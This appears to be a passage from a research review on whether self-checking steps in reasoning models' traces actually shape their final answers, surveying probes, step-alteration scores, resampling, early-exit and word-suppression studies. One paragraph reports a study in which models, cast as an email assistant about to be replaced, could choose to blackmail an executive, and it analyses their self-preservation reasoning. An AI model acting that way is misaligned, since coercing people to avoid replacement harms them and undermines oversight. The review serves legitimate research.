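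Many models may have been trained with almost no penalty for extra tokens. Boppana and colleagues point out that standard reasoning models learn mainly from rewards for correct results, which do little to encourage brevity or stating a conclusion early. The model that Zhang and colleagues stopped early had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's traces, so it may write checks because those traces contained checks, regardless of what its own activations indicate. *Drop the Act* (2026) tries to change the incentive by basing part of the reward on a probe that detects continued reasoning after the answer is settled.

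Another explanation is that random sampling, the usual way of generating text, hides the model's readiness to stop. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested a search that explored several continuations at once and kept those with the highest average probability per token. On 100 MATH-500 problems, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 92% accuracy with an average response of 2,609 tokens, compared with 84% and 3,419 tokens for random sampling. When the marker that ends the reasoning appeared on one of the retained paths, the model usually ranked it first. Random sampling can miss such a path if an early token on it is improbable. But the search also selected better reasoning, so the shorter responses may not come from better stopping alone.

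*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, lists another possible explanation, that long checking begins when a model's quick first answer conflicts with its later reasoning. These explanations could all be true, and no experiment here distinguishes between them.

### What a probe or a forced answer leaves open

Information that a probe can decode may play no part in producing the answer. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied the carries in addition. In 340 + 68, the tens digits add up to 10, so a 1 carries into the hundreds. Probes on Olmo-3-7B-Instruct recovered the carries from its activations. Dalton then replaced activations with those from a matched problem that had the opposite carry, expecting one particular digit to change. This produced the predicted answer in none of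 the 64 test pairs. A method that learned which part of the activations to swap succeeded in 12.5% of pairs. The probes were accurate but did not identify activations that could be swapped to control the answer, though the model might still use carry information in a form or place that these interventions missed.

A probe may also pick up the word the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on a synthetic reasoning task with several possible answers. They probed Qwen3.5-4B's activations just before it first named a wrong candidate. One probe predicted that candidate 96.6% of the time, but a probe for the final answer scored 22.1%, close to the 18.6% expected by chance. The model's reasoning mode was off, and it wrote its working as ordinary text.

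This objection is weaker for the MMLU results. Han and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B with reasoning on and used the same kind of probe as Boppana and colleagues. The final answer was easier to decode than the next option mentioned, and the probe beat its baseline by 40 percentage points even before the model had referred to any option by letter. On questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time, so it was picking up the model's answer rather than solving the question.

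Changing the activations gives better evidence that an early leaning has an effect. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied whether two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, would call an external tool. A probe predicted the decision before any reasoning, with an AUC above 0.9. Its accuracy dipped early in the trace, then recovered, and the early and late readings agreed more than 80% of the time. The researchers then pushed the activations along the direction that separated "tool" from "no tool". At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, test and direction of the push. Pushing along an unrelated direction reversed none. The traces often included reasons for the new decision. However, the push continued while the model was reasoning, so it did more than alter an initial leaning.

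The evidence for answers to questions is more limited. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) often reversed the yes-or-no answers of older instruction-following models in this way. In the one reasoning model they tried, they could partly decode the answer in advance but had little success changing it.

A model can also change its answer after strongly favoring another one early on. In another of Boppana and colleagues' examples, DeepSeek-R1 had to predict the output of a line of Python 3. The probe rose to 90% for the answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38 the trace mentioned the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another option. Stopping at 90% would have prevented this correction. The 215 confident traces exclude such cases because confidence in the final answer had to stay high to the end.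 We know the answer held in those traces only because the model finished them.

Forced answering has a similar problem, because it makes the model commit to an answer when it might have kept deliberating. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge this and add that later text might be useful in ways a forced answer doesn't measure, such as supporting a follow-up conversation.

Zhou and colleagues show that an answer forced partway through reasoning can differ from the one the model eventually gives. They took 90 points in the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B where it already had the right answer to a MATH-500 problem, and inserted a sentence that claimed an error and gave a wrong answer. When they forced an answer immediately afterwards, the model was right 32.2% of the time and repeated the planted answer 64.4% of the time. When they let it continue, it finished with the right answer 93.6%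 of the time, compared with 94.4% without the false hint.

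## Whether checking steps affect the final answer

Suppose a model has correctly worked out that 17 × 24 = 408 and then writes, "Let me check: 25 × 17 = 425, and 425 − 17 = 408." An experimenter can test whether this check affects the answer by altering it and seeing whether the answer changes. If altering a step makes almost no difference to the answer, the step is decorative. Probes can show when a model favors an answer, but not which sentences led to it.

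### Altering the numbers in a step

In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) propose the True-Thinking Score as a measure of how much checking steps affect the final answer. They first applied it to small reasoning models in October 2025, and in 2026 they added newer models with up to a trillion parameters.

One method treats each sentence of a trace as a step. It alters a step by shifting its numbers by 1, 2 or 3 in either direction, or deletes the step if it has no numbers. It then cuts the trace at that point and adds the words "The final result is" to force an answer. The step's score comes from comparing the probability of the model's original answer with and without the change.

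They make this comparison twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. The second comparison is meant for steps that repeat a result the model has already reached, such as the check of 408. Altering only the check may have no effect, because the earlier steps still lead to 408. When those steps are altered too, the check may be the only text that points to the right answer.

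The score is the average of the two changes in probability, ignoring their signs:

score = ½ × (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

The table shows how three hypothetical checks of the answer 408 would score. The number before each arrow is the probability of answering 408 with the check intact, and the number after it is the probability with the check altered.

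| Check | Earlier steps intact | Earlier steps altered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 0.98 → 0.97 (change 0.01) | 0.05 → 0.03 (change 0.02) | 0.015 |
| Influential in both cases | 0.95 → 0.60 (change 0.35) | 0.70 → 0.20 (change 0.50) | 0.425 |
| Redundant, but used when needed | 0.98 → 0.97 (change 0.01) | 0.53 → 0.03 (change 0.50) | 0.255 |

A purely redundant check can never score much above 0.5, because one of its two changes is close to zero.

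### How many steps score near zero

On AIME problems, steps by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored about 0.03 on average. Only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3, and 2.3% above 0.7. The 2.3% figure in the paper's abstract provides little information about checking, because a check that only confirms correct work cannot score above 0.7.

The share of steps scoring near zero is more relevant. On MATH problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps scored 0.005 or less, compared with about 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Zhao and colleagues also found many low scores and a few high ones on everyday multiple-choice questions. There were few numbers to alter, so they had GPT-5 distort the wording of each step.

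They report that about 12% of checks scored below 0.005 in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 21% in OpenReasoning-Nemotron-1.5B. Most checks met that threshold, but it is very low. In a separate experiment on the Nemotron model, steps that scored below 0.03 were hard to tell apart from steps that scored zero, so the share of checks with negligible influence is probably higher than these figures.

When Zhao and colleagues sorted the low-scoring steps by type, most were intermediate calculations and far fewer were checks. Calculations are very common in mathematics traces, so they could make up most of the low-scoring steps even if a check were more likely than a calculation to be decorative. The sorting also relied on cues such as "verify" and "sanity check", so it would have counted some checks that lacked such wording as calculations.

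Zhao and colleagues also removed low-scoring steps from traces. At a pruning rate of 50%, trace length fell from 732 tokens to 488, a cut of one third, although the paper's text gives 66%. If the answer stays the same after pruning, the removed steps were not needed to reach it, but they may still have been valid checks of reasoning that was already correct.

### Redundant checks and empty ones

A sound check of a right answer should leave it unchanged, so the first half of the score will be near zero however careful the check was. The second half is more informative because there is an error to fix. If the altered working leads to 411, and the model answers 411 even after correctly calculating 408, then it did not use the result of its check.

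Even the second half of the score can be low because the model is already certain of its answer. A strong model can work out 17 × 24 from the question alone and may answer 408 whatever the trace contains. The score is the same whether the probability of 408 stays near zero or near one. In one example, Nemotron3-Nano checked that a trigonometric expression simplifies to cot x. Altering the check changed the probability of that answer by less than one part in a hundred billion, whether the earlier steps were intact or altered. Those changes alone don't show whether the model ignored the check or was certain without it. Such certainty may have raised the figure for Qwen3.6-35B, since a capable model can probably answer many MATH problems with little written working.

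Zhao and colleagues partly answer this question. They report that when a check scored near zero, altering the steps before it could always turn the model's right answer into a wrong one, even though the check might contain ample information to recover the right one. In those cases the model relied on the earlier steps rather than the check. This is the paper's best evidence that some checks don't affect the final answer.

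One of their examples asks for the side of an octagon made by cutting the corners off a 10-inch square. The model got 10√2 − 10, or about 4.14 inches. It then wrote that it would compute this more accurately, expanded √2 to eight decimal places, and arrived at 4.14 again. Every sentence of the check scored below 0.005. (The check also took the formula for granted, so it could not have exposed a mistake in the geometry.)

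*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) counts revisions to try to rule out that checking steps are real but redundant. In 314 responses, the model took 1,704 steps after it appeared to have committed to an answer, and the answer never changed during those steps. The paper argues that real verification would have produced at least a few revisions. That follows only if some of the committed answers were wrong and a check could have exposed the error.

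A more persuasive result from the same analysis is that 90.1% of these steps moved the probability of the committed answer by less than 0.001, though that probability averaged only 0.85. A useful check should raise confidence even when it confirms the answer. Suppose an answer has an 85% chance of being right, and a check would catch half of all errors without ever raising a false alarm. If the answer passes, its chance of being right rises to 0.85 / (0.85 + 0.15 × 0.5), or about 92%. If the model's probabilities reflect its chance of being right, a check that leaves them unchanged has probably given it no new information.

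### Making a model use a check it had ignored

Zhao and colleagues then tried to make models' answers depend on checks that had not affected them. They subtracted the average activations for steps that scored zero from the average for steps that scored at least 0.9, and added the resulting direction to the activations at each token of a chosen step.

The test used traces in which a correct check scored near zero and altering the earlier steps had made the model answer wrongly, so accuracy was zero before steering. Steering the model at the check restored the right answer in about 51% of these traces.

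The result shows that the ignored checks often contained usable information, but not that steering made the model verify anything. Steering also increased the model's attention to the step, and a check such as the one on the octagon states the answer outright, so the model could have copied 4.14 from it.

To gauge roughly how specific the direction is, Zhao and colleagues took cases where the model had kept its right answer despite a step with altered numbers, and steered it to follow that step. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, this made 50 to 56% of the answers wrong, depending on the problem set, while steering along a random direction of the same size did so for at most 4%. The effect was weaker in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, at 14 to 38%.

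The opposite test, in which steering had to make the model disregard an altered step that had misled it, gave much less clear results. On AIME problems, this worked in 91.2% of the Nemotron model's cases, but steering in the random direction worked in 76.5%. All these figures come from whichever layer gave the strongest effect.

### Letting the model continue

Forcing an answer straight after a step can miss the step's effect on later reasoning. "Let me try another method" contains no result, so it may barely change a forced answer, yet all the later work may depend on it. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) let the model continue its reasoning instead. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it. From the second set, they used only those in which the model wrote a clearly different sentence, and measured how much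 their final answers differed from those in the first set.

Bogdan and colleagues studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on ten MATH problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, using one right and one wrong trace for each. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed uncertainty (including backtracking, such as "Wait, I made a mistake earlier") had the most influence on the final answer. When the researchers forced the model to answer immediately instead, calculations had the most influence. The smaller DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B showed the same difference.

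Bogdan and colleagues found that sentences verifying earlier steps had less influence than plans and backtracking. They left out everything after the point where more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer, so their study provides little evidence about late confirmatory checks.

One reasoning trace contains a real self-correction. The model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first calculated 20, by counting four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits. During this reasoning, the chance that a continuation would reach the correct answer fell steadily. It rose sharply when the model began converting the number to decimal. The conversion gave 419,430, which has 19 binary digits. The model flagged the conflict with 20, rechecked both conversions, and found that it had counted a leading zero. Forcing the model to answer right where it began the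 conversion did not reveal that sentence's importance, because the model had not yet done the calculation.

A check can also influence a trace without testing the mistake in it. In another problem, the model had to find how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book. It counted 48 fours in the units place, where there are 49, and so got 89 instead of 90. Late in the trace, it decided to recheck the hundreds place, where its count was right. This decision made the model 41 percentage points more likely to go on to state its final answer.

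### Similar checks with different effects

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, also resample continuations, but they track only the chance of reaching the trace's original answer. Bogdan and colleagues instead measure any shift in the answers. If a sentence moves a third of the continuations from one wrong product, 398, to another, 418, it counts as influential by their measure, even if the chance of getting 408 stays the same.

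Du and colleagues found two similarly worded checks in a trace on a geometry problem that the model eventually answered correctly. In the first, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and should check again, which did not change its chance of reaching the correct answer. In the second, it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A and found a wrong sign, which raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%.

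Steps like the second are rare. Du and colleagues call a step consequential if it very probably changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. In mathematics solutions by Qwen3-1.7B with its reasoning mode off, 1.8% of steps were consequential, and the share was lower with reasoning on. In correct solutions with reasoning off, expressions of uncertainty and self-checks were the types of step most often consequential, but the model wrote few of them.

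These steps are also hard to identify by reading them. Du and colleagues trained language models to rank steps by importance and examined the top 0.5%. In correct solutions, 8 to 16% of those steps were consequential, while an ideal ranking would have reached about 72% given the noise in the measurements. In wrong solutions, 55 to 60% were consequential, close to the limit for an ideal ranking. This may be partly because wrong solutions often have a consequential step where the model states its answer, which is easy to spot.

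### Why the tests disagree

Chen and colleagues replaced a step with a corrupted or incompatible one, let the model continue freely, and counted the step as important if the change often made a successful trace fail. On ten questions, pruning raised the average importance of the remaining steps from 0.41 to 0.88, which they take as a sign of substantial redundancy. But if the model notices and repairs the corruption, the original step looks dispensable, so good self-correction lowers the importance score. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by forcing the model to answer immediately, but their method misses steps that affect the answer only through later reasoning.

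| Study | What changes | What the model does next | When a useful check can score low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | The numbers in the step | Answers at once | Its benefit comes from later work |
| Chen and colleagues | A corrupted step replaces the original | Continues | The model repairs the damage |
| Bogdan and colleagues | A different sentence by the same model replaces the original | Continues | The model makes the same check later |
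| Du and colleagues | The model writes the step afresh | Continues | The model would nearly always succeed anyway |

The last row implies that the more reliably a model corrects itself, the lower each correction scores. Suppose a model has written 17 × 4 = 58. If it catches the error in half of its continuations, the sentence that corrects it raises the chance of the correct answer, 408, from about 50% to nearly 100%. If it catches the error in 95% of continuations, the same sentence adds at most 5 points, too few to count as consequential.

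Du and colleagues accept that a logically necessary step can score zero, but argue that the measure still shows which steps change the expected outcome. The problem nonetheless weakens one of their conclusions. In 61% of Qwen3-1.7B's responses with reasoning on, the model was more likely than not to succeed at every point of the trace, compared with 24% with reasoning off. They infer that reasoning mode helps because more problems are effectively solved before the response begins, rather than because the model recovers more often along the way. But they estimated the chance of success from complete continuations, which include any later checks and repairs, so a model that reliably fixed its own mistakes would also look likely to succeed from the start.

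Resampling can also understate a check's effect because the model makes the same check again a few lines later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by resampling until an idea stopped coming back and using only continuations in which nothing similar appeared. They tried this on a fictional scenario in which an AI email assistant, about to be replaced, can blackmail the executive responsible. The ordinary measure gave every type of sentence roughly equal importance, while the stricter one gave more to plans and almost none to statements about self-preservation. They did not report a similar analysis of checks in mathematics.

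The same study raises a doubt about artificial edits in general. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that expressed doubt, suggested a pause or questioned the plan. Handwritten sentences hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail, while sentences the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects. The model would also be unlikely to write an altered number, so Zhao and colleagues may have underestimated the influence of some steps. On MATH problems, however, 32.3% of the model's own sentences had no visible effect on the next lines, compared with 9.2% of the handwritten ones.

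## What happens when reflection is cut short or suppressed

Removing reflection and seeing whether the model still gets the right answer is a more direct experiment than altering single steps. Software can end the trace when a signal suggests the answer is ready, or block the words that usually open a reflection. Most of this work aims to save tokens rather than to study checking, but several papers report that accuracy holds or rises, and infer that much of the reflection was unnecessary. The versions described earlier, stopping at the first candidate answer and suppressing every recheck, lowered accuracy by one to four points.

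### Stopping when a trial answer looks certain

Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, introduced an early-exit method called DEER that needs no training. Whenever the model writes "Wait", the software removes the word and prompts the model for a trial answer. It records the probability of the likeliest token at each position in that answer and takes the average:

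C = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

A three-token answer whose tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.92 has a confidence of 0.96. If the confidence exceeds a threshold, the software inserts the marker that ends the reasoning, and the model writes its final response. Otherwise the software discards the trial answer and the model continues reasoning from the "Wait". In tests on MATH-500, a threshold of 0.95 worked well. Lowering it to 0.9 shortened the output only slightly more and reduced accuracy a lot.

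These are the results for two models that DeepSeek had trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces:

| Test | 14B: full trace (%) | 14B: DEER (%) | 14B: length saved (%) | 32B: full trace (%) | 32B: DEER (%) | 32B: length saved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 86.0 | 87.0 | 43 | 89.2 | 88.6 | 54 |
| AMC 2023 | 82.5 | 77.5 | 49 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 25 |
| AIME 2024 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 42 | 56.7 | 63.3 | 34 |
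| GPQA-Diamond | 52.0 | 52.5 | 41 | 48.5 | 59.1 | 41 |

The biggest gains came on the hard benchmarks, though ten points on AIME is only three problems. In the conference version, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the evaluation to 11 models and 10 benchmarks and reported average gains of 0.3 to 5.0 points.

Less reasoning can give better answers, and one of the printed examples suggests why. The model has the right answer after its first stretch of reasoning, tries another approach, gets a different result, and then checks back and forth until it reaches the token limit without giving any answer. Stopping such a trace early preserves the right answer. With hindsight and an answer key, *Settle* (2026) stopped Qwen3-4B at the point where its answer became right and stayed right. On MATH-500, this raised accuracy from 85.6% to 94.4% when traces were limited to about 8,000 tokens, but only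 from 94.0% to 95.4% when the limit was twice as high, so most of the apparent benefit of stopping came from finishing within the limit.

### Early exit on later models

DEER has worked less well on newer models. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) compared ten stopping methods on the same recorded traces. On mathematics and science questions, DEER lowered accuracy for all five models. PUMA, a 2026 method that waits until new steps seem redundant and the trial answer is both stable and confident, did better on three of the five.

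| Model | Full trace (%) | DEER (%) | PUMA (%) | No reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 59.0 | 57.3 | 56.4 | 29.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82.4 | 77.3 | 79.9 | 38.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 80.2 | 68.6 | 65.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82.1 | 74.0 | 78.4 | 51.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 74.9 | 71.5 | 72.0 | 29.7 |

Nguyen and colleagues mostly used default settings, so tuning the threshold for each model might have reduced the losses. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) introduced another successor, which has the model judge whether its own reasoning is sufficient. An adapted version did slightly better than DEER on Gemma and much worse on the other four models. The losses also depend on the task. On coding problems, DEER slightly raised gpt-oss-20b's score but lowered Qwen3.5-9B's from 53.0% to 44.5%. On questions that test for false beliefs and made-up facts, Qwen3.5-4B scored 56.9%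 with its full trace, 46.5% with DEER and 52.4% with no reasoning.

Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, give an example of how a stopping rule can go wrong. Qwen3-32B had to work out Allen's age ten years from now, given that another person's age and his are in the ratio 7:11 and add up to 162. The correct answer is 109. They made the model answer at seven points in its 1,060-token trace, and it gave 99, 99, 112, 119, 109, 109 and 109. A rule that stops once two successive answers agree would have returned 99, which is Allen's present age.

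Dong and colleagues' own method, LearnStop, asks the model for a provisional answer at up to 14 points in a trace. At each point, a small classifier uses the model's confidence, the stability of its answers, the length so far and the density of words like "wait" to estimate whether stopping is safe. Dong and colleagues call a question lost if the full trace gets it right and the shortened one doesn't. They set the stopping threshold on questions with known answers so that, with 95% confidence, the model loses at most 5% of questions. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and task, rules based on one signal, such as DEER's confidence, saved fewer tokens under the same limit than cutting every trace at one fixed length. When a rule was set on one benchmark and used on another, it lost more than 5% of questions in 18 of 44 pairings.

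### Reasoning that continues after the cut

Inserting the end marker doesn't always end the reasoning. Yang and colleagues had noticed this with QwQ-32B, and Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, studied it in four models on five mathematics and science benchmarks. After DEER cut the trace, the model sometimes kept reasoning inside its answer, including writing "Wait", and then wrote a second end marker. This happened in 34% of responses from QwQ-32B and 16% from the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, but only 1 to 2% from the other two models. The last column below counts the tokens in both the trace and the answer.

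| Model | Full trace (%) | DEER (%) | Reasoning tokens saved (%) | All tokens saved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 51.7 | 42.5 | 26 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 76.9 | 73.3 | 22 | 4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.5 | 82.9 | 32 | 26 |
| QwQ-32B | 83.1 | 83.2 | 44 | 9 |

QwQ-32B's reasoning trace shrank by 44% with no loss of accuracy, but much of the missing reasoning had moved into the answer, so the total reduction was smaller.

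Koh and colleagues then discouraged the continuation by increasing the model's attention to the inserted marker. Among the 99 MATH-500 responses in which the 14-billion-parameter model had kept reasoning, accuracy fell from 91.9% to 79.8%. Among 44 such responses on GSM8K, it fell from 84.1% to 68.2%. So the hidden continuation had been making up for some of the reasoning DEER removed. The same intervention slightly raised accuracy on the remaining responses, which was enough to cancel the loss on MATH-500, so the average accuracy there did not show it.

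### Blocking the words that open a reflection

*Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) introduces NoWait, which lets the model decide when to stop but suppresses certain words. Wang and colleagues chose the words by running QwQ-32B 32 times on AIME 2025 and picking out frequent words associated with reflection. The list includes "wait", "hmm", "alternatively", "check" and "verify", as well as ordinary words such as "but", "other", "now" and "any". For each model, they found every token containing a listed word and removed unreasonable matches by hand, such as "Ohio", which contains "oh". During generation, NoWait gives the tokens still on the list such a low score that the model almost never picks them.

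The figures below are accuracy without and with the block, followed by the share of tokens saved.

| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3 → 95.5 (30%) | 73.3 → 71.3 (16%) | 66.7 → 68.0 (31%) |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0 → 96.0 (28%) | 70.0 → 69.3 (26%) | 59.3 → 62.7 (23%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5 → 96.7 (13%) | 81.3 → 83.3 (16%) | 66.7 → 64.4 (14%) |

Wang and colleagues used AIME 2025 both to choose which words to block and to test the method, which is a flaw, though probably a small one for models other than QwQ-32B. The more serious problem is that the result depends on the model. With the words blocked, the 4-, 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 models did about as well as Qwen3-32B on AMC, but they lost more than five points on AIME 2024 and more than twelve on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues attribute this to training, since the smaller models learned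 by imitating a larger one while Qwen3-32B learned by reinforcement. Model size could also explain the difference, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations. Models that reason about images lost accuracy as well. Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking fell from 34.8% to 27.5% on EMMA-mini, a hard visual benchmark, while using 60% fewer tokens.

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, tried nearly the same thing in the same month. Their thinking-token penalty blocked eight expressions, including "wait", "hold on", "maybe" and "but", in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. It shortened responses by about 31%, and they report that average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks barely changed, from 43.9% to 44.0%. But the individual scores in the same table average 41.5% before and 40.9% after, with losses of 1.5 to 1.7 points on four benchmarks and gains of 0.8 and 1.8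 on the other two.

All responses had a limit of 8,192 tokens, and the unmodified model averaged more than 7,200 on both AIME tests, so it must often have hit the limit. In a separate error analysis, the penalty cut the share of failures that Ding and colleagues attributed to excessive reflection or truncation from 86% to 37%. The penalized model should have scored higher because it finished many more of its answers, but it didn't. This suggests that the blocked reflections had been somewhat useful, and that gains from the newly completed answers offset their loss.

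There is little evidence on how NoWait affects the newest models. Nguyen and colleagues left NoWait out of their comparison because it rewrites the trace instead of choosing where to end it. The savings would presumably be smaller for Qwen3.8-27B, which writes "wait" much less often than older models.

### What unchanged accuracy can prove

Blocking reflection words may not remove the checks themselves, so a stable score doesn't show that the checks had no effect. On one AMC problem that Wang and colleagues print, Qwen3-32B under NoWait still rejected a false root and substituted its solution into both original equations. The unblocked trace derived essentially the same algebra five times. In this example, the block removed repetition, but the model kept the check that could have exposed an error.

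A stable average can also hide losses that are offset by gains on other questions. In Dong and colleagues' terms, the drop in accuracy is the share of questions lost minus the share gained, where a gained question is one that only the shortened trace gets right. A method that loses 3% and gains 3% leaves the score unchanged, even though cutting reflection changed the outcome on 6% of the questions. Easy questions dilute the losses further, as the results for the smaller Qwen3 models show. The hard tests are also too small to reveal rare losses. If reflection corrects one answer in a hundred, removing it from a run of AIME's 30 problems lowers the number of correct answers by only 0.3 on average.

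A fall in accuracy is also hard to interpret, because the intervention itself may do damage. When Koh and colleagues prevented the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from writing a second end marker, average accuracy dropped from 73.3% to 69.4% and the answers got longer, even though no reasoning had been removed. Blocking "but" and "now" throughout a trace could easily be as disruptive.

These experiments can show only that a given model can do without certain text on a given set of questions. Even that requires a generous token limit, separate counts of the questions the model newly gets wrong and newly gets right, and a look at whether the checks have reappeared in other words. The final answer may not be all that matters, either. Nguyen and colleagues found that some right answers from shortened traces had weaker supporting reasoning, which makes the work harder to review.

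### Redundant checks and insurance

One of the traces in Nguyen and colleagues' paper contains both a useful check and needless repetition, two kinds of reflection that these experiments tend to lump together. gpt-oss-20b had to find the number that, multiplied by 997, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 1,000. It got 333, then checked that 997 × 333 = 332,001, which leaves a remainder of 1. The check didn't change the answer, but it would have exposed almost any wrong one. The model then restated 333 several times and derived it again by another method. Since the multiplication had already confirmed the answer, the restatements were redundant and the second derivation nearly so. Deleting only the repetition leaves the answer intact, and so does deleting everything after the first 333, but the second deletion also removes the check that would have caught an error.

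A check of that sort works like insurance, and whether to pay for it depends on what an error costs. Let n be the number of tokens the reflection uses, c the price of a token, L the cost of a wrong final answer, and q the share of answers that the reflection repairs minus the share it spoils. The reflection is worth keeping if

q × L > n × c

Suppose tokens cost $10 per million, and a 1,000-token check yields a net gain of one correct answer per thousand. Each check costs one cent, so it pays for itself if an error costs more than $10. On a 500-question benchmark, the expected gain would be half an answer. In a bookkeeping system where a wrong figure costs $500 to fix, the same check saves an average of 50 cents for each cent spent.

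The table repeats this calculation with measured values that Dong and colleagues report for Qwen3-32B. It compares LearnStop, under its 5% limit, with the full trace, again assuming a price of $10 per million tokens.

| Test | Tokens saved per question | Extra errors per 1,000 questions | Error cost above which the full trace is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 474 | 29 | $0.16 |
| MMLU-Pro | 405 | 27 | $0.15 |
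| MATH-500 | 1,029 | 24 | $0.43 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 950 | 7 | $1.36 |

The break-even points are low. On grade-school problems, where halving the trace looks most attractive, stopping early saves about half a cent per question and loses money once a mistake costs more than 16 cents. Someone who generates millions of practice problems and discards the bad ones might reasonably accept that trade-off, but few people would accept it for a dosage or an invoice. The GPQA-Diamond figure is very rough because each test used 99 questions and the difference is less than one answer.

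These calculations include everything after the stopping point, even first-time work that the model had not yet finished, so they overstate what the checks alone contribute. They also leave out the extra time a longer answer takes. Repeated sampling usually beat critique and rewriting at equal cost in small non-reasoning models, so the tokens in a longer trace might prevent more errors if the model used them for fresh attempts.

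## What happens when a model is made to keep thinking

Cutting a trace short removes reflection that the model would otherwise have written. Software can also add reflection by making the trace longer. A reasoning model ends its trace with a special token. If the software blocks that token and adds the word "Wait", the model has to continue, and it often starts to review what it has just done.

*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, January 2025) introduced budget forcing, in which software either ends a trace at a token limit or extends it by blocking the model's attempt to stop and adding "Wait". In the paper's example, the model is asked how many times the letter r appears in "raspberry". It spells the word out but drops one r of the double r, and counts two. When the software adds "Wait", the model rereads the question, spells the word correctly and answers three.

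This still counts as intrinsic self-correction as long as the software adds "Wait" to every trace and not only to those with wrong answers.

### The original result

Muennighoff and colleagues made their reasoning model, s1-32B, by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from a Google Gemini model. They then tested it with and without budget forcing.

| Test | Questions | Without (%) | With (%) | Net extra right answers |
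|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 50.0 | 56.7 | 2 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 2 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 56.6 | 59.6 | 6 |

The method became famous for raising scores on AIME, but the gain was two more problems solved. The scores also come from zero-temperature decoding, with no repeated sampling to show how much they might vary.

The researchers stopped the model from ending its trace two, four and six times, and accuracy on AIME leveled off at six. Doing this too often could send the model into repetitive loops. They also argued that prolonging one trace works better than voting over many, because a majority vote over as many as 64 answers from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct did not match s1-32B. However, s1-32B had extra training that the voting model lacked, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of prolonging the trace.

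### Forty more revisions

In *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (February 2025), Zeng, Cheng and colleagues took the idea further. They tested five open-weight reasoning models (QwQ, LIMO and three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1) on 90 AIME problems. They removed the final answer from each finished solution, added "Wait" or "Alternatively" (whichever the model rated more probable), and let the model continue. They repeated this 40 times.

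QwQ and the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 model lost accuracy steadily. LIMO and the two larger R1 models improved at first and then fluctuated, with no further benefit after about ten rounds. In every model, the share of answers that went from wrong to right stayed below 10%. The models often just kept the wrong answer they had:

| Model | Wrong answers kept (%) |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-32B | 72 |
| R1-Distill-14B | 70 |
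| R1-Distill-1.5B | 58 |
| LIMO | 54 |
| QwQ | 32 |

QwQ abandoned about two thirds of its wrong answers but rarely reached the right one, so most of its revisions must have replaced one wrong answer with another. Its low figure is therefore not a good sign. The larger R1 models had the opposite problem, since they mostly repeated their earlier reasoning and kept the same answer.

Zeng and colleagues also found that the improvements in LIMO and the larger R1 models came mainly from short solutions. This may be because "Wait" helps a model that stopped too soon, though short solutions may also come from easier problems.

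### More varied answers or better ones

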